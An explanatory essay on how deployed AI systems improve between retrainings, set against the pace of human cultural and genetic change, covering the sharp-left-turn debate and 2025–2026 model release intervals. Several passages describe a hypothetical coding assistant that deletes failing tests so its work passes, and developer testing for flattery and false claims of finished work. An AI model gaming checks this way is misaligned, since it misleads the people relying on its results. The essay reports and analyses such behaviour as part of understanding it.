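# How fast AI systems improve between retrainings, and how that compares with genes and culture

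## The two timescales being compared

An AI system built on a large trained model can become more capable in two ways. Its developer can train the model further and release the result, which happens at intervals. People can also improve the system at any time without changing the model, by giving it better instructions, tools, or notes to consult, or by improving how they work with it. Humans similarly change slowly through genes and quickly through culture, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether this similarity helps predict where AI is heading.

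### What training changes and what use leaves alone

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a *weight*, that sets its strength. When the model makes an error on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of an AI model into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not well suited to any particular job. Post-training follows, and it shapes how the model behaves and uses tools. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a chosen set of examples. Another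 is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after deployment, but the model can still learn temporarily from the text in its context window, the limited stretch it can process at once. If an engineer pastes in three examples of the company's date format, the model will probably write the fourth date the same way. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan distinguish this in-context learning from the permanent kind that changes weights. They compare the permanent kind to genetic evolution and in-context learning to an organism's ability to adapt within its own lifetime. In-context learning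 therefore resembles individual learning but falls short of culture, because the model loses what it learned when the session ends unless something outside it keeps a copy.

The *harness* can keep a copy. It is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control flow, and many writers call it a scaffold. The same model can do more in a better harness, which is why the safety report distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. According to the report, developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release. Each update produces new weights, so even a small one belongs to the slow channel.

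### A coding assistant over two months

A hypothetical software team uses a coding assistant that runs on the same weights for two months. Most of what the team does follows *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page on memory for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

Every session starts with a fresh context window. In the first week the assistant keeps putting new functions in the wrong folder, and the engineers keep correcting it, because each correction is lost when the session ends. In the second week one of the engineers writes an instruction file with the build commands, folder layout and team conventions, and the harness loads it at the start of every session. Anthropic advises writing rules concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation", and keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably.

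In the third week the team connects a test runner using a hook, a command that the harness runs at a set point, such as after each file edit, regardless of what the model outputs. The assistant now gets the failure message during the session and tries again, whereas before a person found the bug the next morning. By the fifth week the assistant is also writing lessons from the engineers' corrections and its own debugging to a file. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever limit comes first, into each new session.

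Last, the team reorganises code review. The assistant reads every proposed change first, and the engineers concentrate on the risky ones. When they catch something the assistant should have known, they add a line to the instruction file. The team now gets much more out of the assistant than it did on the first day, although the weights are the same.

| Change | Who made it | What a later training run could draw on |
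|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The customer | The text, since the harness loads it into every session |
| Test runner | The customer connected it; the developer built the hook mechanism | Commands and test results that appear in the session |
| File of lessons | The model wrote it, through a memory feature that the developer built; the customer can edit or delete it | The portions that the harness or the model reads into a session |
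| Reorganised code review | The customer | Very little, because most of the change lies in who checks what |

Some of the improvement between retrainings comes from the developer. The memory feature requires a minimum version of Claude Code, so a customer can gain it by updating the software, without new model weights.

Whether any of this is used for training depends first on the contract. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains new models on coding sessions from consumer accounts when the user has the setting that allows this turned on. It does not train generative models on sessions under commercial terms unless the customer has chosen to provide the data. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds an exception for consumer conversations flagged for safety review, which the company may use to train models for its safeguards team. Deleting a conversation keeps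 it out of future training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*.

So the invented team, which would most likely be on a commercial plan, contributes nothing directly to training unless it opts in. The developer could still learn from the team indirectly if an engineer complained about a fault, because it might then reproduce the fault and write its own training exercises to target it. Such exercises can teach a model not to delete failing tests, but they seem unlikely to teach it the team's whole way of reviewing code.

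### Releases, feedback and improvement

The example involves three distinct quantities that people often confuse. The *release interval* is the time between one public update of a developer's weights and the next. *Feedback latency* is the time from an event in deployment to the first release of weights trained in response to it. The third quantity is the speed at which the deployed system improves, which depends on the *deployment-time gain*, an improvement in what a deployed system can do that involves no change to the weights.

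A made-up example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the developer releases new weights on day 0, day 60 and day 120. On day 10 the team reports that the assistant sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code. The developer has already settled the training data for the day-60 release, so the report first affects the weights released on day 120. The release interval is 60 days, but the feedback latency is 110 days. Releasing every 30 days would not shorten that latency much if the developer still settled the data just as far ahead. Between day 0 and day 60, the share of the team's tasks that the assistant finishes without rework rises from 40% to 55%. This deployment-time gain of 15 percentage points could not have been predicted from the release interval or the feedback latency.

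The *unshaped gain* is the part of the deployment-time gain that no training update has yet responded to. Suppose 6 of the 15 points came from the test runner. Other customers had connected test runners months earlier, and the developer trained the day-60 weights in response to how the assistant used those test runners. After that release, the unshaped gain is the remaining 9 points. (Real gains rarely split so neatly, because a test runner helps an assistant more when it also has good instructions.) The 9 points may consist entirely of things the developer would be glad to see, but no training run has yet reinforced or discouraged them.

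Percentage points on one team's tasks also can't be used to compare a better harness with a bigger training run, so researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a given technique. If a new harness raises a test score as much as training with five times the compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. The figure measures the size of an improvement, not how quickly it arrived.

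### Genes, culture and the sharp left turn

Humans inherit from earlier humans through genes and culture. Genes pass from parents to children at conception, and natural selection changes how common a gene is only as its carriers leave more or fewer descendants than other people, so each round of selection takes a generation. Culture is what people learn from one another by imitation, by teaching and, much later, by writing. A technique can pass between neighbours in an afternoon, outlive its inventor and become the starting point for a better one. Other animals have some culture, as when young lions learn to hunt from their elders, but human culture has built on itself more than theirs has. In the comparison with AI, the weights correspond to genes, and the instruction files, lessons and working habits correspond to culture.

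The comparison is motivated by a worry about control, which Nate Soares named the *sharp left turn* in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The term refers to a hypothesised sudden, broad rise in an AI's capabilities that its alignment training does not keep up with. Alignment means the fit between the AI's goals and the ones its developers intended. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expected that some AI would at some point begin to perform well far outside the situations it had trained on. It would master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled feats, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expected that its alignment would not extend as far as its abilities.

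Soares's central evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving offspring and relatives, and it did so through hunger, lust and other drives that served that end well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason about reproduction in the abstract, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. Soares argues that capabilities and goals develop differently because many different training situations teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards its developers' goals. He adds that he does not mean an AI that redesigns itself, since humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

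This argument does not require the weights to stay fixed, since a jump of the kind Soares describes could happen during a training run. He also says little about culture, which appears in his post as one of the explanations his critics offer for human success.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) attributes the human jump in capabilities to culture. Most of what each animal learned died with it until culture could pass on growing amounts of learning. After that, Pope argues, capabilities accumulated several orders of magnitude faster than they had through evolution. He holds that an AI developer could repeat this only by giving an inner learning process vastly more optimisation than the training around it and then leaving it unsupervised. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope wrote that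 a sharp left turn requires both a sudden rise in generality and the breakdown of alignment that had previously held. By that definition, the coding team's 15 points, or even 50, would not qualify on their own.

The reply also points out that training already affects the fast channel. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the two models, released in April 2025, to use tools and to reason about when to use them. A developer can prepare a model for a test runner before any customer connects one, whereas natural selection could not prepare anyone for writing before writing existed. A commenter under Pope's post made the related point that training can act on the contents of the long written reasoning that models now produce while they work, but evolution could not act on what an organism perceived.

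This seems right and weakens the analogy, but it concerns only general preparation. Practice with many kinds of tools will help the assistant run the team's tests, but that practice cannot have been shaped by a lesson the assistant wrote down last Tuesday.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also finds evolution a poor match for AI training, and offers a story instead. A designer called Ev builds the first humans, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, leaves, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, birth control and video games. Her design has not changed, but she is surprised by how much her creations worked out while nobody was checking. Byrnes grants that developers can check far more often than she did. When he wrote, he thought that publicly available models could build on their own discoveries only within a context window or through training. A file of lessons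 loosens that restriction a little by carrying selected discoveries from one session to the next, though they still have to fit in the context window to have any effect.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room an inner learning process has before the outer one corrects it. One commenter there doubted that measuring slack would end the argument. The commenter expected people on Pope's side to concede if there was a lot of it, but thought people on Soares's side would not be reassured by finding only a little, because they also doubt that humanity can and will make good use of whatever slack there is. The measurement is still worth having because it could change one side's mind. For deployed AI systems, it would mean measuring how much can accumulate in the fast channel before training, the slow one, responds.

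## How far cultural change outran genetic change in humans

Both sides in the dispute over the sharp left turn assume that human cultural change far outpaced genetic change, but they rarely quantify the gap. Existing figures range from about 1.5 to about 100,000, and much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

### Counting brain updates

The largest figure comes from Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, meaning two small adjustments to what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. He also assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on through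 culture, which leaves about 120,000 updates per generation.

He thinks the true ratio could be higher. He regards the inputs as conservative, and he thinks a single brain update probably accumulates more information than a single round of selection, because the brain is likely the better learner.

This is a count of updates, and nobody knows how much adaptive change an update produces. Most of a child's learning goes into walking, talking and recognising faces, which every other child also learns and which add nothing new to the culture. A round of natural selection acts on all the genes of a whole population at once, whereas the 1.2 billion updates occur in one brain. The share of learning that outlives the learner is also an assumption, and the ratio is proportional to it. If that share is one millionth, the ratio is about 1,200.

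Pope's argument depends less on the exact ratio than on his claim that human capabilities jumped once people's knowledge began to survive their deaths. Counting updates can't test that claim.

### Measuring pots, arrowheads and beaks

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the anthropologist Charles Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The technologies came from the archaeological record and included stone arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipe stems and Iroquois longhouses. He used only simple dimensions such as length, width and thickness, which let him compare a pipe stem with a finch's beak on the same scale.

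That scale uses a unit called the *darwin*. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) per million years. If a trait averages x₁ at the start and x₂ at the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years, then:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

The logarithms make this a measure of proportional change, so a beak that grows by a tenth counts the same as a longhouse that grows by a tenth. If potters thickened their pots from 5 millimetres to 5.5 over a century, the rate would be about 950 darwins.

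The technologies changed at a simple average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, though rates varied enormously within both groups. Perreault did not base his argument on these averages, because a rate in darwins depends heavily on the time between measurements.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the average knife blade in a region gets 4% longer in one year, then fluctuates in length, and after ten years is still only 4% longer than at the start. Measuring over the first year would give a rate of about 39,000 darwins, while measuring over all ten years would give about 3,900. Both measurements are correct, but over the longer interval the reversals cancelled out. Limits on a trait also lower the rate measured over long intervals. A beak still has to crack seeds and a knife still has to fit a hand, so the trait eventually stops changing while the years in the denominator keep adding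 up. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* points out that only steady change in one direction gives the same rate over every interval.

Measured rates of change fall steeply as the interval lengthens. The line Perreault fitted to the animal data gives about 14,700 darwins over one year and about a quarter of a darwin over a million years. Anyone who compared living animals measured over a year with fossils measured over a million years would therefore find that the living animals seemed to evolve nearly 60,000 times faster, purely because of the difference in interval. Comparing recent inventions with the fossil record involves the same mistake, and it could produce a gap almost as large as Pope's without any real difference between culture and genes. The effect also partly explains why culture seems to have been speeding up, since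 archaeologists usually have to measure change in older remains over longer intervals.

A fair comparison therefore needs equal intervals. From his fitted lines, Perreault calculated typical rates for each kind of change:

| Interval | Animal bodies | Technologies | Technologies relative to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins (about 1% change) | 76,104 darwins (about 1% change) | 1 |
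| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.4% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6% change) | 348 darwins (42% change) | 5.7 |

Over a year, culture changes only slightly faster than animal bodies do. The gap grows over longer intervals because the animals' rates of change fall more steeply. When the interval is 1,000 times longer, the total change in technologies (in logarithms) is about 16 times larger, while the total change in animal bodies is only about 4 times larger. Culture's lead seems to come more from changes that keep adding up over centuries than from rapid change early on.

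Many of the animals in the sample breed far sooner than people do, which gives them an advantage when change is measured per year. Perreault therefore repeated the analysis with change per generation. He assumed a human generation of 20 years and left out the fossils because their generation times are uncertain. By this measure, culture changed faster than the animals did over every interval, including those shorter than a human generation. Culture thus lets a long-lived species keep its large brain and long childhood and still change its tools about as quickly as a short-lived species changes its body.

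These measurements have weaknesses that affect the comparison in different ways. A thicker pot isn't necessarily a better one, so the rates mix improvement with fashion and chance, and the animal rates have the same problem. Archaeologists often can't tell a rapid change in one people's tools from the arrival of a different people. Perreault used only populations that stayed in the same place, which probably excluded some of the fastest cultural changes. Some of the quick changes in animals may reflect how individuals grew under different conditions, with no change in genes. Perreault also doubts whether pots and arrowheads can stand in for social norms, political institutions or computers.

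Culture can also change slowly. He notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next.

### Pop songs against moths

Lambert, Leroi and colleagues emphasized that overlap much more in 2020. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they collected 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked many traits in each collection over several decades, such as loud guitars in the songs, wheelbase in the cars and "grief and sorrow" as a topic in the novels. They compared the rates of change with those of wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth, and found that modern culture generally changed at about the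 same speed.

Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, attributed the result to cycles in taste. Guitar rock sounds fresh after a few years without it, so musicians imitate it until listeners tire of it, and later someone revives it. Music therefore changes a lot from year to year but little over fifty years. Perreault's knives and arrowheads would show the same pattern if fashion drove their changes.

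The comparison favoured the animals, because biologists had chosen to follow those species in the hope of seeing them evolve within decades. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that these animals probably mark the upper limit of how fast bodies evolve. The cultural data, however, left out computers and mobile phones. Leroi told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that his team had no suitable data on either, and that computers would almost certainly have evolved very fast.

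Perreault told the same outlet that he had a different objection. The animals in the study breed roughly once a year, but he thought biologists should compare the pace of cultural change with the pace expected of a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects changed faster than human biology. He still thought the comparison with animals was sensible, because a new song takes about a year to write, record and release, so a pop song's "generation" is about as long as a moth's.

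An equation from animal breeding helps to sort this out. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint by two researchers at the University of Maine, use it to compare the two kinds of inheritance:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait over a given time. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inheritance. The selection differential, S, is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average. G is the length of a generation. Suppose selection and heritability together lengthen a species' wings by one millimetre per generation. The wings then grow by a millimetre a year if a generation takes one year, but by only a twentieth of a millimetre a year if it takes 20.

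So both men can be right. If songs change as fast as moths, and if moths and people change by similar amounts per generation, then songs change about 20 times as fast as human bodies could. Nobody has shown that the second condition holds, so the 20 is only an illustration. But Perreault's choice of generation time is the right one for comparing human culture with human genes.

Waring and Wood think culture can have the advantage in every term of the equation. Genetic generations last a decade or two, while a person can learn something and pass it on within seconds. Teachers correct their pupils' mistakes, which can keep copies close to the original and so raise heritability. Having many teachers tends to weaken selection, because it averages over good and bad teachers, but learners also choose to imitate successful people, which strengthens it. The preprint offers this argument as a way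 of reasoning about how fast culture could change, and doesn't give measured values of S and h² for cultural traits.

### 88 million years of mammals

The best-known recent estimate is based on territory instead of traits. Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimates how much evolution an ordinary group of mammals would have needed to spread as widely as people have.

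He began with range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders, according to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026). He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and the variety of their body sizes. These relationships let him estimate the age and number of species to expect in a mammal group that covers as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles.

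Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reported that genetic evolution took about 88 million years and some 2,200 species to match the spread of humans across the planet. Humans took about 300,000 years, so genetic evolution took about 290 times as long. Humans also remained a single species, and all eight billion people together are less genetically diverse than some individual populations of chimpanzees.

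That figure is far above the 5.7 in the table, and the longer period explains only part of the difference. If the lines Perreault fitted in 2012 held out to 300,000 years, a long extrapolation from data about pots and arrowheads, technologies would have changed about 17 times as fast as animal bodies. The rest of the difference presumably comes from what each method can measure. Moving into the Arctic took a combination of warm clothing, shelter, hunting methods and knowledge of the ice, and measuring the dimensions of any one object would miss most of that.

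The 88 million years is a typical figure for mammals, and individual species depart widely from it. Grey wolves, a single species, cover about half as much land as humans do. Age looks like a loose guide to range. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examined 26,345 lineages and found that older ones tend to have larger ranges, but the standardised effect was only 0.16, so a species one standard deviation older than average had a range only about a sixth of a standard deviation larger. Perreault worked with whole genera, families and orders, where the relationship may well be stronger, and he had two other indicators besides age. Even so, oceans and competitors stop many animals from spreading, and a lineage's age includes that time.

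Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the research, agreed that culture was probably a key to human success, but told Scientific American that the decisive factor could instead be social cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these. The calculation compares humans with other mammals, which differ from us in all of these ways at once, so it can show that people spread unusually fast but not which difference was responsible.

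How finely humans divide up land gives some separate evidence for culture. Perreault compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups, and he describes humans as a generalist species made up of specialist groups. A Kalahari hunter-gatherer and an Inuit hunter from Greenland, for example, might not last long in each other's environments. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* found that the average mammal's range is nearly 250 times larger than the average territory of an ethnolinguistic group (a people with its own language). That fits the idea of many local specialists, but it also fits a simpler possibility raised in the same paper, that languages split faster than species do and so end up with smaller territories.

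### Why other animals did not do the same

None of these measurements explains why the jump happened in humans. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Pope's explanation is speculative at best, because non-genetic inheritance is old and widespread.

Animals inherit more than genes. Young beavers inherit dams, mothers pass on useful microbes, and hormones in the womb affect how offspring develop. Many young animals learn by watching their parents. Human culture is also *cumulative*, a term that *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses for building on earlier inventions until people have practices that no single person could have devised.

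Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. They make up about 10% of the neurons in the areas of monkey cortex where researchers have studied them, which he takes as a sign that the monkey brain already devotes a good deal of capacity to imitation. If any species could have become much more successful simply by passing on more of its learning, and the brain capacity to do so already existed, it is odd that none did before humans.

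This objection is a problem for Pope's arithmetic as well as his history. If an ape passed on a hundredth of the share that Pope assumes for humans, its culture would still change about 1,200 times faster than its genes by Pope's count. Yet no ape has spread across the planet or built on its inventions as people have. Either the apes' share is far smaller than that, or the amount passed on is not what mainly set humans apart.

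Kulveit leans towards the second possibility. He suggests that the turning point may have come when some ideas or habits began to spread to more than one new person on average, so that they multiplied as genes do. From then on, many brains were searching for useful ideas at once, and the search continued when individuals died. People discovered fire, symbolic language and the division of labour this way. He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by half. People there might have been able to remember such a string long before anyone found it, but their fitness would still rise suddenly once somebody did.

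One reply to Kulveit was that the older channels can't carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language, so they don't help explain why civilisation took off. This is a fair point about beaver dams, but it concedes much of Kulveit's argument, because language is the sort of invention he has in mind, one that could arrive fairly abruptly and then make many other things possible.

*Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* considers another possible explanation, that genetic changes weakened some instincts and so made room for learned behaviour. A commenter on Pope's piece thought humans had gone through at least two jumps, one when they became behaviourally modern and another when enough modern humans came together. The commenter found Pope's account plausible for the first jump but could not see how it explained the second.

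The evidence may never settle whether unusual human traits gave rise to culture or resulted from it. Kulveit estimates that human genes have been evolving under the influence of culture for about ten thousand generations, so a trait that is unusual in people today may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, Chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but that does not mean the first dogs had a capacity for docility that had gone unused. This uncertainty matters to Pope's wider argument that the human example can be set aside because its mechanism is known and AI training lacks it.

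### How genes followed culture, and when they had no need to

Human genes kept changing after culture began to change faster. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* explains that a population can adapt genetically through variants some of its members already carry, or through a useful new mutation once one arises. Both routes take generations. The paper raises the possibility that when humans entered a new environment, or their old one changed, they adapted culturally well before they adapted genetically, but it cautions that researchers still know little about how people adapt culturally to a new environment.

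Among the Inuit, cultural change came first and made later genetic change possible. Their ancestors could live in the Arctic because of clothing, buildings and hunting techniques that they refined over many generations. That way of life came with a high-fat diet, which, according to *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges*, then led to selection for genes that help the body process fatty acids and distribute fat.

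Dairying is the textbook case. Many people lose much of their ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after early childhood. In several populations with a long history of herding, genetic variants for *lactase persistence*, which is keeping this ability into adulthood, have become common. These variants are of little use to adults who have no milk to drink, so selection did little to favour them until people kept dairy animals. Before the variants became common, herders also had a cultural remedy, because fermenting milk into yoghurt or hard cheese removes much of the lactose.

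The cheese example shows why it is misleading to treat culture as just another feature of the environment. A cultural practice can change in response to a problem it created, which changes how much an individual gains from carrying the helpful gene, whereas a cold climate stays cold however people cope with it. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* argues more generally that culture is a second system of inheritance that itself evolves, so it can alter the course of genetic evolution in ways that a change of weather would not. It argues that geneticists looking for traces of past selection should take this into account.

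Waring and Wood believe that the balance has been shifting towards culture for a long time. Their 2021 review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, concluded that culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution and weakens the capacity for genetic adaptation. They took the argument further in *BioScience* in 2025. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes their claim that culture now routinely "preempts" genetic change, solving problems before selection can do much about them. For example, glasses correct poor eyesight, and Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth. Both weaken selection against the genes involved by dealing with their consequences.

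Drinking milk and eating an Arctic diet were cultural changes that created new selection pressures, and genes slowly responded. Glasses removed a pressure instead, so there may be nothing left for genes to respond to. Faster cultural change can therefore widen the gap between culture and genes without leaving people any worse adapted, at least while opticians and hospitals remain. Waring and Wood accept that condition, and expect survival to depend less on individual genetic traits and more on the health of societies and their institutions.

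Their evidence for the difference in speed is mostly broad. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* (2025) summarises it as genetic change over decades to centuries and cultural change over days to years. Perreault warns against this kind of comparison between typical genetic and typical cultural intervals. The examples of glasses and surgery are more persuasive, because in each case culture solved a problem that genetic change did not solve over the same period.

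Waring and Wood also make a bolder claim, that reliance on culture is turning human groups into something like individuals, much as single cells once joined to form animals. They present this as a theory and plan to test it with long-term data. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that the framework doesn't carry over to societies, which typically don't reproduce as units as cells and animals do. That criticism, if right, undermines the comparison with animals, but culture would still solve some problems faster than genetic change, as when people with poor eyesight get glasses long before selection could improve their eyes.

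## How often models are retrained, and how old the feedback is

AI developers release new weights every few weeks, so even retraining, the slower way AI systems improve, is fast compared with genetic change in humans. But newly released weights may contain nothing learned from the past several months of use.

### Releases from August 2025 to November 2026

The first table lists OpenAI's named text and coding models from GPT-5 onwards. Most dates up to April 2026 come from a table of models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The date for GPT-5.3 Instant comes from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the models). Dates after April 2026 come from OpenAI's index of releases, except for GPT-6.2. Its date comes from *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendor announcements by the tutorial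 site TecAdmin.

| Date | OpenAI models | Days since its previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with mini and nano versions | – |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 26 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| 17 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | 12 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37 |
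| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 77 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 |

The median gap is 27 days. The table leaves out voice and image models, models for vetted security specialists, and the Pro versions, which use more computing power on hard problems. It also leaves out GPT-5.2-Codex, because the changelog gives only the date it reached the API. Counting any of these could only shorten the gaps.

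Most of the Anthropic dates come from the company's *Release notes* (2026). The date for Opus 4.1 comes from Epoch AI, and the last date comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so each pair counts once.

| Date | Anthropic model | Days since its previous release | Days since the last model in the same line |
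|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | – | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | – |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 | 111 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 141 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 133 |
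| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | 57 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 60 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 90 |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 357 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

Anthropic's median gap between releases is 24 days. The release interval at both companies is now usually three to four weeks, so calling it "months-long" is out of date.

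Customers mostly see slower change, because they tend to stay with one line of models, and "months-long" is still accurate for a single line. Opus received new weights about every two months in 2026, a pace that 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* also noted in July. OpenAI's leading general model changed about as often, with gaps of 49, 77, 56 and 75 days between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Sonnet users waited between three and nearly five months each time, and a company that ran its high-volume work on Haiku waited almost a year.

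A customer can also keep using an older model when a new one comes out. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a team can keep the same weights for a year.

Some updates also arrive without a new version number. OpenAI gives developers access to the model behind everyday ChatGPT under a fixed name, and it periodically replaces the snapshot behind that name. Its changelog lists replacements on 10 February, 16 March, 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Three of them fall within the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If each brought new weights, as the word "snapshot" suggests, ChatGPT users waited at most 27 days for new weights during that period.

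Some announcements look like retraining but are not. On 3 February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights had not changed. On 7 October it announced "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone", which seems to have widened access to GPT-6 and added an interface, so it is not in the table.

### New pretraining or more post-training

New weights can come from a fresh pretraining run or from further post-training of an existing model. The difference matters for feedback because a developer can in principle repeat post-training much more often than pretraining. Readers can't tell from a version number which of the two happened.

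GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a new training run. OpenAI attributed the model to its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that it also drew on advances in pretraining. The smaller models that followed are harder to classify, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says only that the company trained them "with similar methods", which could mean separate pretraining runs or something cheaper.

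Anthropic's descriptions are just as general. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states that it pretrained Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on large datasets and then gave them "substantial post-training". That is true of almost any modern model, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic pretrained each one from scratch.

Training-data cutoffs, the dates at which models' data stops, are weak evidence of whether models share a base. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have data up to January 2026, which would fit a single base model with more post-training each time. But Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also appear to share a cutoff, and they can't share a base in any simple way, because Opus is much larger than Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line. A developer can evidently use one collection of data for several pretraining runs.

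### From a failure to new weights

Before retraining can correct a coding assistant that sometimes deletes failing tests, someone has to notice the problem. A single deletion looks like a one-off mistake, and the pattern becomes clear only across many sessions, some of which nobody reviews until much later.

Next the developer needs training material. It can collect real sessions where users allow that, or build an exercise in which the model has to get past a failing test to finish a task. The exercise also needs a scoring rule. Rewarding the model whenever all remaining tests passed would teach it to delete more tests, so the developer has to check that the original ones are still there. Some of the work may start from users' reports. Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5's training may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted.

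The next step is training. Post-training alone can probably correct a fault like this one, though the correction may have to wait for the next run.

Developers then test the model, because training that fixes one behaviour can disturb others. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering the user or claiming to have finished work that was not done. The amount of testing depends partly on how capable the model is. Haiku 5.5 is much less capable than the most advanced models, so Anthropic used only automated tests of its ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, without the human experts and participants it uses for stronger models. Anthropic's most capable models may therefore take the longest to correct.

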